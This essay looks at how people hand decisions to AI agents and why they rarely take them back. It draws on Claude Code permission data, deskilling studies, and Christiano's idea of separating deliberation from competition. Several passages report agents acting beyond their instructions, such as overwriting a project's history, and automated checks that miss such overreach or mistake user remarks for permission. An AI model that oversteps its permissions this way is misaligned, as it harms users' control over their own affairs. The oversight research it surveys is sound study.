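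In a 2003 study of how strong defaults can be, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. The share who agreed was 42% when people had to opt in, 82% when they were donors unless they opted out, and 79% when there was no default. Johnson and Goldstein suggested that people may take a default as a recommendation, that changing it takes effort, and that giving up what one already has feels like a loss. These reasons also apply to a settings page, where most people care less about the choice than they do about organ donation.

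Defaults first slow the growth of delegation and then speed it up. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, writes and runs software on a user's computer. It originally asked before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. That article introduced an optional mode in which a second program screens the agent's actions instead. At first, users who wanted fewer questions had to switch modes. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans started in auto mode, so it was users who wanted to approve each action who had to switch. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps, according to an update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

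Anthropic had a safety argument for the switch, since in its tests the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. The switch did not change the setting for anyone who had pinned a different one, but for everyone else the last step in the sequence needed no decision from the user. According to *Getting started with your dot*, OpenAI's Dots became available by default to eligible large organisations on 18 November unless an administrator opted out. That gives employees access to an agent but does not yet give the agent authority over anything.

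*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. Rosa can still untick every box, so her formal authority is the same as on the first day.

### Rivals who delegate more

Kulveit and colleagues argued that firms that keep close human oversight lose ground to firms that don't. Individuals could face similar pressure when they compete for flats or jobs. Anthropic reports that among its business customers' staff, those who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes than those who don't. Managers tend to notice a difference like that, but it may exist because the more productive programmers adopted auto mode first.

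In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), competing agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees for a week. The agents interviewed each person for under ten minutes beforehand and did not consult anyone during the bargaining. In the round that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought a man a duplicate of the snowboard he already owned.

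In two of the parallel rounds, Anthropic secretly gave some people a stronger model and others a weaker one. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer (the median price was $12). Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the asking prices people had set. People with weaker agents rated their deals just as fair. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one round and the weaker in the other, 11 preferred what the weaker one got them.

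The experiment compared better agents with worse ones, so it can't show what happens to someone who insists on doing her own haggling. But it does complicate the idea that pressure from rivals leads people to delegate more, because Rosa won't delegate more to keep up if she can't tell she is behind. Companies that track every price can see when they are behind, and are the most likely to respond.

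### What programmers have done with their agents

Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale, and their use provides the best record of how delegation grows. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. In Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The increase was gradual, which Anthropic interpreted as users steadily building trust.

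Experienced users also interrupted more often. People with around ten sessions stopped the agent in 5% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), while more experienced people did so in around 9%. The researchers think this is because beginners check each action beforehand and rarely need to step in later, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. They argue that good oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action.

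Other results in the study fit that reading. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The agent stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Between October and January, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. This growth was steady and did not jump with each new model, which suggests that people were giving the agent more freedom as well as getting better software.

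There are other possible explanations. Anthropic points out that Claude Code asked for every approval by default at the time, so some users may just have been changing a setting they never liked. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder work. The users in the comparison all signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. People who dislike handing work to an agent would rarely use it that often.

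The most common reason people interrupted, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Only 5% of interruptions changed what the user wanted. A person can closely supervise how the work gets done and still seldom reconsider its purpose.

In June, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 sessions from around 235,000 people, list the meaningful decisions in each and judge who had made them. Users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each message from a user set off about ten actions on average. The typical figure was about five for novices and about twelve for experts, so the people who understood their task best handed over more work at a time.

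That is encouraging because it suggests people can delegate a great deal of labour and keep most of the direction. Still, some planning decisions credited to users may have been choices from a list. In the February study, the agent's most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches it had proposed. The June study excluded sessions that run without a person present, which are a substantial share of use, and its seven-month average doesn't show whether the users' share of planning was shrinking.

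The growth of delegation is easiest to see in standing permissions. Anthropic reported in August that, as of June, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run certain commands without asking. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

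Many of these rules permit more than they seem to. Anthropic counts 5% that allow any command outright and another 43% that allow nearly as much, such as a rule allowing any program written in Python. A Python program can delete files, send messages or move money if the computer it runs on can, so a user who added that rule because they were tired of approving small scripts may have allowed almost everything.

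### From software to the rest of life

These figures show that people who could check every action often stop doing so within months and give the agent more permissions over time. The figures are much weaker evidence about whether Rosa would let an agent choose her city. Programmers can test code before using it and restore an old version if it fails. They can usually tell within the hour whether the agent did what they asked. Rosa might need three years to find out whether moving was a mistake, and she would never know how her life would have gone if she had stayed.

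The split between planning and execution may not carry over either. A programmer can specify a website without caring which files it uses. When Rosa asks her delegate to make sure her father is looked after, choosing between a nurse, a care home and her own spare room is most of what she has to decide, even though it sounds like execution.

Anthropic thinks trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking an agent's work takes real effort. But it could also grow faster there. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reviews earlier findings that people rely on automation when they trust it more than themselves, and that a few visible errors can cut that trust sharply, even when the system is still better than they are. Visible errors therefore slow the growth of delegation, but they have less effect where errors are hard to see or where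 a very competent delegate makes few of them.

People say they would delegate less in some parts of life than in others. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of various tasks they would want it to do. They were more willing to hand over communication and travel than physical or mental health. Those who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less of it, while those who had already used AI for a task wanted more. This last finding would fit a pattern in which using AI leads people to delegate more, but people who like automation would also be the first to try it.

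Respondents open to some automation also described in their own words how they would want the AI to work. They asked it to do the task or produce the result itself in about 48% of the answers and asked for help or collaboration in 66%, and some asked for both. They explicitly kept a right to review, override or make the final decision in only 8.8% of the answers.

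## Why delegated decisions are hard to take back

Rosa can still untick every box in her delegate's settings. Suppose one spring she unticks all the medical ones because she wants to manage her own treatment again. She no longer knows how to compare two drugs or what to ask a consultant, and she can't say why her dose changed in the winter. The clinic has closed its phone line because almost all its patients book through delegates. By the end of the month she has missed a prescription and paid $300 for a test that the delegate would have got her insurer to cover, so she ticks the boxes again.

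Nobody stopped her from taking over, but she gave up because she was out of practice and had lost track of her own affairs, the clinic had arranged its work around delegates, and she could see exactly what she lost by doing worse on her own.

Losing track of a situation is a separate problem from losing skill. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, distinguish an expert who hasn't followed the current situation from one whose skills have faded. A retired accountant could keep her skills and still not know what is in her own pension if a delegate ran it. A loyal delegate could fill in much of what she missed with a good handover note. But if Rosa had handled things herself, she would also have learned things nobody thinks to write down, such as how her father sounds when he says he is fine but isn't.

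She can't undo the clinic's arrangements on her own, just as someone who gives up a smartphone can't make the car park take coins. Her own affairs will have changed too. With a delegate she can keep four savings accounts and follow a treatment that needs adjusting every week, but she might have to simplify both before she could manage them herself. Some programmers are already in a similar position. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that some experienced developers attempt different kinds of task now that they have agents. If they gave up the agents, they might have to give up some of those projects too.

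To measure how much AI speeds developers up, METR paid them $50 an hour to work on their own projects and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Between 30% and 50% said they left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Others refused to take part, though the pay, which METR had cut from $150 an hour, probably put some people off. The developers may well have been right that working without AI would slow them down. METR thinks AI probably does speed them up now, although its first study, in early 2025, found that experienced developers took 19% longer with it. If Rosa takes decisions back, the losses are just as easy to see, such as a bill or a missed prescription, but whatever she gains by deciding for herself is harder to see.

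### Two thresholds

A simple model with invented numbers shows how delegation can outlast the reasons for it. Score choices by how well they turn out for Rosa. Her own choices are worth 60, and she values deciding for herself at 15, so she delegates once the delegate's choices are worth more than

60 + 15 = 75.

After years without practice, her own choices would be worth only 45, and relearning would cost her 10. She still values deciding at 15, so she takes the decision back only if the delegate's choices fall below

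45 + 15 − 10 = 50.

When the delegate is worth between 50 and 75, Rosa's choice depends on whether she has already delegated. Suppose the delegate was worth 80 when she handed over her treatment decisions, and later drops to 60 because her illness has become unusual, but she still keeps it. A twin sister who had never delegated, offered the same delegate, would keep deciding for herself and be 15 better off than Rosa. Neither is making a mistake, given her current position.

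Lost skill accounts for 15 of the 25 points between the thresholds, and the effort of relearning accounts for the other 10. If a little practice would bring Rosa's choices back up to 60, she would take over again as soon as the delegate fell below 65. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on whether skills come back.

A superhuman delegate may never fall anywhere near 50. Suppose it stays at 95. Rosa would then have a reason to take over only if she came to care more about deciding. Before she delegated, she would have kept the decision if she valued making it at more than 35. Now she would have to value it at more than 60. Someone who comes to regret having so little say must therefore care much more about deciding than she would have needed to at the start, and by then she may be out of the habit of caring.

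### What happens to unused skills

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling as making worse decisions after algorithmic help is removed than one would have made without ever having it. This is hard to measure because people also gain experience and their work changes over the same period. In a simple before-and-after comparison, either change can look like an effect of AI.

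The best-known result comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to spot growths in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres used the AI only on some days, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share of unaided examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

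That is a large drop for such experienced doctors in three months, and it has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did nearly twice as many procedures in the second period. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the extra workload might account for the result. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls hard to reconcile with a loss of skill. Even with the AI running, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before it was introduced. That difference could be chance, but a change in patients or pace would explain it as well as a loss of skill would.

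A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% with the AI and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Their final rate was not statistically significantly different from their first.

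Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since researchers measured unaided work while the doctors were still using AI on other days. But the experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the AI, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose anything. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline, though the doctors may have been improving with experience anyway. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed the clinical evidence that relying on AI can impair performance and concluded that it doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

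There is better evidence that people learn less when AI does the work for them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 mostly junior software engineers had to write two pieces of code using a programming library they didn't know. Some had an AI assistant that could produce the code on request. On a quiz straight afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

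How the engineers used the assistant seemed to matter. In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), those who relied on it to write or fix their code averaged under 40% on a test, while those who used it to understand what they were doing averaged 65% or more. Only two to seven engineers followed each pattern, and they chose how to use the assistant, so keener learners may have asked better questions. The study also didn't retest them months later.

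*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a larger trial with about a thousand high-school students. Access to GPT-4 raised their maths practice scores by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam, taken without it, by 17%. Both trials concern learning, so they bear more on someone who gets a delegate at sixteen than on Rosa, who once ran her own affairs. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, beginners are also the most fragile, because even modest delegation can start them toward full dependence. Someone who has never managed her own money can't resume doing so, as Rosa can.

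People may also stop trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, which corrected a flaw in the first, one group worked through fraction problems with an AI that already had the answers, and another group worked without it. The first group then lost the AI without warning and solved 71% of the last three problems, against 77% for the other group.

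Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions. Liu and colleagues think that AI leads people to expect answers at once. Those who said they had mostly used it to get answers skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 7% in the group without AI and 5% among those who had asked for hints. Here too, people chose how to use the AI, and the full groups with and without AI did not differ reliably in how much they skipped. But if the explanation is right, Rosa's month was difficult partly because she was no longer used to getting stuck.

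### Skills worth keeping

Most sailors can't navigate by the stars, but they still control where they go. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation and then brought it back in 2015 in case satellites failed or were attacked, but a weekend sailor doesn't need to prepare for that. Rosa can safely lose a skill if, without it, she can still tell what she wants and notice when she is heading toward something else.

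Anthropic made a similar distinction when explaining Shen and Tamkin's quiz, saying that as AI writes more code, remembering exact syntax matters less and being able to read code and see why it fails matters more. Gan and Gan likewise separate producing work from judging whether it is correct and fit for use. Rosa could forget how to fill in an insurance claim without losing much, but she would lose more if she could no longer say what her treatment is for or what she would give up to live near her father.

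People may learn to judge work partly by doing it. The engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, and Anthropic thinks this is probably how they got better at finding errors. The skills that fade first may also be the ones worth keeping. Gan and Gan cite simulator evidence that airline pilots who rely on automation retain their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. They add that people needn't keep doing every task that taught them a skill, since simulations or designed exercises might work instead, though someone would have to check that they do for each skill.

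With a superhuman delegate, Rosa couldn't check the medical reasoning however much she practised, though a second AI could do it for her. She would still have to judge what matters to her. These experiments studied doctors looking for polyps and engineers writing code, and none measured whether people get worse at judging what matters to them when they stop making choices. Sunstein's point that people develop their preferences by choosing makes such a loss plausible, but it is so far an extrapolation.

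### When people do take decisions back

People sometimes drop an algorithm quickly. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people became less willing to use a statistical forecaster after watching it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They also lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake. After one dreadful flat, Rosa might likewise take back a decision that the delegate still makes better than she does.

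Algorithm aversion therefore does slow the growth of delegation, but it is not well targeted. People in a forecasting experiment haven't spent years getting out of practice, so they can give up the algorithm more easily than Rosa could give up her delegate. The aversion may also be easy to overcome. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey report that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them even slightly. Letting Rosa adjust how adventurous the delegate's suggestions are might be enough to keep her from leaving, although it would give her hardly any more say.

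People can also relearn some lost skills faster than they first learned them. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who experimented on his own memory in the 1880s, relearned lists of syllables in less time than he had taken to learn them. In the model in Park, Kim and Han's *The enrichment paradox* (2026), however, people with very little skill left learn very slowly. By its equation, someone who had lost everything would start relearning about 25 times more slowly than someone who had kept half. Park, Kim and Han assumed this and didn't measure anyone's recovery, and most people learn to run their own affairs within a couple of decades of birth, despite starting with no ability to do so.

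A loyal delegate could also help Rosa return to making her own decisions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practised communicating with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. The training improved most of the abilities tested by about 0.98 standard deviations, a large effect. In the two-threshold model, such coaching would make relearning easier and Rosa's own choices more valuable afterwards, but only if she does the practising herself.

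### What Rosa needs in order to take over

The right to dismiss her delegate is of little use to Rosa unless she knows which decisions it makes for her and can judge them. She also needs someone who will deal with her directly, and enough money and patience to accept worse results for a while. She doesn't have to manage alone, and could ask her doctor, a friend or another delegate for help. But if she hands everything to another delegate, she is no closer to making the decisions herself.

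Rosa may also overestimate what she can still do. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people averaged 0.22 more correct answers a minute with AI than they later did without it, when they solved about 3.4 a minute. That is a modest difference over a short experiment, but Rosa has had two years of excellent results with her delegate, from which she can learn almost nothing about how she would do without it, so she can find out only by trying.

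How much ability she must keep in reserve depends on how much time she would have for relearning. Gan and Gan give an invented example in which an organisation's staff and software check for errors together. With the best software, they catch 99.3% of errors, compared with 86.8% with the worst. But the organisation with the best software stops paying for practice, and when the software first fails, its staff catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at the organisation with the worst. The staff start retraining at once, and within ten periods the gap shrinks to 6 percentage points.

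Until retraining takes effect, people have only their existing skill to deal with errors. Gan and Gan calculate that if people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to help, they must start with about 1.37 times the skill they will need. Rosa could probably take a year to relearn how to manage her savings without much harm. But if a surgeon needs an answer from her by Friday, she won't have time to relearn what she needs to understand the question if that would take until autumn.

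## Deciding when the delegate works far faster

A delegate could put thousands of choices in front of Rosa in a morning. She may not have enough attention for them all, and some would expire before she could answer. These are separate problems. More free time or better sorting could help her get through more decisions, but neither would get her a flat that somebody else's delegate took four seconds after it was listed.

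In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that people can lose control of a machine simply by reacting too slowly, like a driver who sees a wall and brakes too late. Even if they are free to criticise what the machine does, they may not understand it until long after the criticism could have helped. He imagined the owner of an automated bottle factory going bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

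Wiener also distinguished being able to stop a machine from knowing when to stop it. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have good muscles but can't stand up, because he can't sense what position his body is in. Rosa's button for halting her delegate may likewise work but be of little use if she can't tell when to press it. Wiener concluded that if a machine's action is too "fast and irrevocable" for people to step in, they had better be sure that they have given it the purpose they really want. That is good advice for someone who knows what she wants before the machine starts, but Rosa is still making up her mind about her father.

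### A budget of attention

Suppose Rosa's delegate makes 10,000 choices for her on an ordinary day. Most are trivial, such as which of two parcel services to use, but 100 are important, meaning that she would want a say in them if she knew about them. She has 30 minutes a day for such things and needs two minutes to understand a choice and make up her mind. She can therefore consider

30 ÷ 2 = 15

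choices a day, and the delegate settles at least 85 important ones without her. The numbers are invented, but modest changes to them don't help much. To consider all 100, she would need three hours and twenty minutes every day.

If the volume grows tenfold and the important choices grow with it, Rosa still considers 15, but now out of 1,000, so the share she considers falls from 15% to 1.5%. Considering them all would take more than 33 hours a day. Even if she gave up her job and spent 16 hours a day on nothing else, she would get through only 480.

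Most of the extra choices may well be trivial, with the delegate haggling over every phone contract while Rosa's life contains no more turning points than before. She could then still consider 15 of the 100 important choices, but something has to find those 100 for her. Suppose the delegate flags every important choice and mistakenly flags 1% of the trivial ones. At the original volume, it flags 100 important choices and 99 trivial ones, so if she picks 15 at random, about half will matter. At ten times the volume, it flags the same 100 important choices and 999 trivial ones, so only one or two of her 15 will matter. A superhuman delegate may sort much better than this, but "important" here means important to Rosa, and she can't check what it left out.

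She can save time by deciding many cases at once, as Bratman's planners do with their policies. A rule that she won't live more than twenty minutes from her father takes two minutes' thought and settles hundreds of listings. But the delegate then interprets the rule, and she won't see the cases in which she would have made an exception.

Anthropic's employees already have more agent output than they can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even people in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for human input caused 80% of the delays in agents' sessions.

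Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck, which makes the waiting sound like a fault in the person. But Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. Rosa could ask the same about her delegate. If it sits idle for a day while she thinks about a nurse for her father, she loses nothing unless something expires.

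### Approving by habit

People who get more requests than they can consider often approve them without paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. The habit is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2010 and 2012 in which few people paid attention to permission screens when installing software, and people accepted consent notices that looked like familiar boilerplate. Agents add a difficulty, because the action itself may not reveal what a person needs to know to judge it. Rosa might approve sending a reference to a landlord without realising that it is the last step in giving up her present flat.

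Anthropic reported in August 2026 that people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for individual actions but reject 39% of its plans. This difference is one reason some designers want people to approve plans instead of single steps. The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't looking, since most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Users may also reject more plans because plans are wrong more often.

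Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study to find out whether people would notice a bad request. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

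Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Claude Code's automated check blocked the command in 937 of the same 1,053 cases, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked just 6 that it let through. Adding a tester's veto to the automated check would have raised the detection rate to 89.6%, or 943 cases.

Testers also did worse as requests accumulated. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check did equally well throughout. Fatigue seems the most natural explanation, although each tester saw only one dangerous request. The figures therefore compare different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start.

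The study has important limits. Anthropic sells the product, commissioned the study, and used the results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment on somebody else's code, so they had nothing of their own to lose. They may have assumed it was safe, or just wanted to finish the session. A person guarding her own savings would probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous requests, though the study can't show how many more.

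Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But an AI model graded the sessions, and people who chose different settings may have been doing different kinds of work.

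The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but notes that the automated check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Earlier in the year, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change isn't permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

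Those misses matter for agency. A program can learn to spot a command that wipes a database because the command is dangerous whoever runs it, but whether Rosa has agreed to something depends on Rosa. She loses little by leaving approval to an automated check that catches accidents better than she does, if catching accidents is all her approval is for. But if her approval is how her wishes affect what happens, the check can leave her with no say even while it protects her from disaster.

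The approvals Rosa gives when she is tired are also poor evidence of what she wants. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. The paper warns against treating repeated approval as growing trust, especially in systems that use past decisions to set future permissions. A delegate that learned from Rosa's clicks could mistakenly conclude that she wanted everything she approved.

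Letting users choose what an agent must ask them about does not ensure that they think about their answers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a version of this arrangement in which people wrote rules saying which actions an agent should allow and which it should ask about. The rules gave reliably weaker protection than ordinary case-by-case approval. People got fewer requests about actions that went too far, but they approved more of those actions. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead under the rules, people had personally approved 133.

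Poor approval requests make the habit worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

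In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain why an important request gets lost among routine ones. People handle routine decisions quickly and by habit, and they don't easily switch to slow, careful thought in the middle of a task. An agent's user also has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each step is accurate, safe and wise. Mitchell and colleagues blame current designs for much of this and think better ones could help people stay attentive.

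Until then, approvals can create a false record of control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Elish's term for arrangements that make people take the blame for outcomes they had little control over. Rosa's approval is on file for every step of the move, so if it goes badly, she will look like the person who decided it. She may also get no warning. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents outpace the people who review them, and notes that this can go unnoticed long before any particular failure.

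### When the answer comes too late

Rosa can also be too slow when she has only one decision to make all day, because thinking more carefully about a flat gives other people more time to take it. Suppose half the good flats in her father's city go within an hour of being listed, half of the rest go in the next hour, and so on. If she takes eight hours to think about a flat, the chance that it is still available is 1 in 256.

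*Relic* (2026) reports the same problem in a system where a person oversees a standing organisation of AI agents. A clearer display helped people understand a situation faster, but the agents' work sometimes moved on while the person was still deliberating. People could keep control by pausing the agents. If every important decision required a pause, though, the organisation would keep stopping to wait for its operator, and a business with competitors might not survive the delays.

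*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), which models several agents competing for one person's attention, treats notifying her, her answering and waiting for her as separate downsides of asking. Rosa's 30 minutes limit the notifying and the answering. Waiting does very little harm when she is deciding on a refund for a television and a lot when she is deciding on a flat. That harm grows as other people's delegates get faster, whatever she does.

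If waiting for Rosa's answer could lose her the flat, she can tell the delegate beforehand what to accept, as people do when they leave a maximum bid with an auction house. She can also let it take the flat now and decide for herself later whether to keep it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed something like the second approach for humanity as a whole.

### Letting delegates compete while people think

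Christiano distinguishes deliberation from competition. He uses "deliberation" to mean thinking about what we want, learning from one another and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. People who are competing feel pressure to hand decisions over to whatever AI is available first, whereas people who are deliberating can wait until they trust an AI's judgment more than their own.

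He expects AI to speed up competition and fears that this will derail deliberation. People could try to pause the competition until they have worked out what they want, but that would mean halting any economic development that might give someone an advantage later. He prefers to separate competition from deliberation. Delegates would earn money, defend their principals and gather influence that could serve many different ends. The principals would take as long as they liked to choose those ends, then direct their delegates accordingly. If the delegates were good enough, how fast anyone thought wouldn't affect the outcome.

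This would suit Rosa well. Her delegate could keep her savings growing, hold a flat in her father's city and keep the lease on her current home while she spent the year visiting him and arguing with her brother. It also relaxes Wiener's demand, because she needn't give the delegate her final purpose at the start and can just tell it to protect her position until she has one.

Christiano imagined people deliberating for ten years or more, perhaps a generation, but conceded that this might be unrealistic. His tentative best guess was that delegates would first reach quick agreements so that slow thinkers didn't fall far behind, and that people would then make up their minds over years or decades.

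Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, doubted that deliberation would go well without competition. He suggested that people may have learned to reason as well as they do partly because of competitive pressure. In his account, the norms of the European Enlightenment spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or raise their living standards. Without that pressure, standards of reasoning might drift or decay, and nobody knows how to prevent it. People might also talk themselves into a bad idea and then have their AI systems lock it in.

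Christiano replied that he saw little evidence of permanent backsliding. Dai answered that he couldn't offer evidence about the far future but was seeing serious backsliding now. Dai thought failures of deliberation could easily reduce the future's potential value by more than half. Christiano guessed at a loss of about 10% from mistakes that the wisest people alive today would avoid, and another 10% from mistakes that are harder to avoid. He thought competition might prevent perhaps half of the first kind but few of the second.

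Their discussion also raised the question of what would keep people thinking if delegates took over the competition for status and money. People think and argue partly to impress others, win allies and advance their careers.

For one person, the worry about motive seems more serious than the worry about civilisation losing its standards. Rosa makes many hard decisions because she has to, as when the lease runs out or her brother wants an answer. A delegate that protects her position perfectly also removes these deadlines, and she may then never get round to thinking about her father's decline, which is painful. Christiano anticipated such a person in Alice, who never wants to think about what to do with her resources and whom competition would ordinarily push aside. In Raz's terms, Rosa would keep the capacity to shape her life without ever using it. A deadline she set herself might help,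 if she couldn't just ask the delegate to extend it.

### Which choices can wait

Many important choices have a slow part and a fast part. Rosa may have only seconds to secure a particular flat at a particular rent, but she has months to decide whether to live near her father. The delegate can handle the flat while she considers the move, as long as securing the flat doesn't commit her to moving. In most cases that seem to move too fast for her to decide, the hurry is about getting good terms, and she probably cares less about the terms than about the larger choice, such as whether to move.

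Settling other star systems is an extreme example of a choice that can wait. When asked about it, Christiano estimated that each year of delay would lose roughly a billionth of the value at stake. Rosa's choice is far smaller, but it can't wait as long. Her delegate can store money and hold leases, but it can't keep her father as he is this spring. If he will recognize her for only one more year, a year of careful thought would use up that time. No rival is hurrying her, so a faster delegate doesn't help.

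Other people's decisions also depend on hers. Suppose Rosa and her brother are discussing how to share the cost of their father's care. If neither yet knows whose delegate will do better, both might agree to split the bills according to what they can afford. If they talk for two years and her brother becomes far richer, he may no longer want that arrangement. Christiano recognised this problem and said he had no real solution, but he suggested a quick minimal agreement under which the parties would avoid learning who was winning until they had reached a better one. Rosa and her brother might do something similar by agreeing on the principle early and leaving the amounts for later.

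A delegate that protects someone's position may have to decide what matters to her. Holding two flats costs money that Rosa could have spent on a nurse. To negotiate with the clinic, the delegate must know what she would give up for a place there, which is part of what she is still working out. It could ask her, but then she would again have to answer questions at its speed. If it guesses, it will rule out some options and make others easier before she has chosen between them.

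Waiting also doesn't increase the number of choices Rosa can consider each day. In the budget above, she left 85 important choices a day to her delegate. If it held them all open for her instead, she would have 2,550 waiting after 30 days. At 15 a day, she would need 170 days to clear them, even if no new ones arrived. Decoupling can give her time for a few large questions, but only if she lets the delegate settle most of the others.

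## How the delegate selects what its principal sees and chooses from

Suppose Rosa decides for herself how to care for her father, and takes as long as she likes. She wants to see him often, keep up her treatment and not run out of money, and these goals stay the same throughout. She could still move to his city, stay at home while a nurse visits him, or have him live in her spare room, depending on what the delegate shows her.

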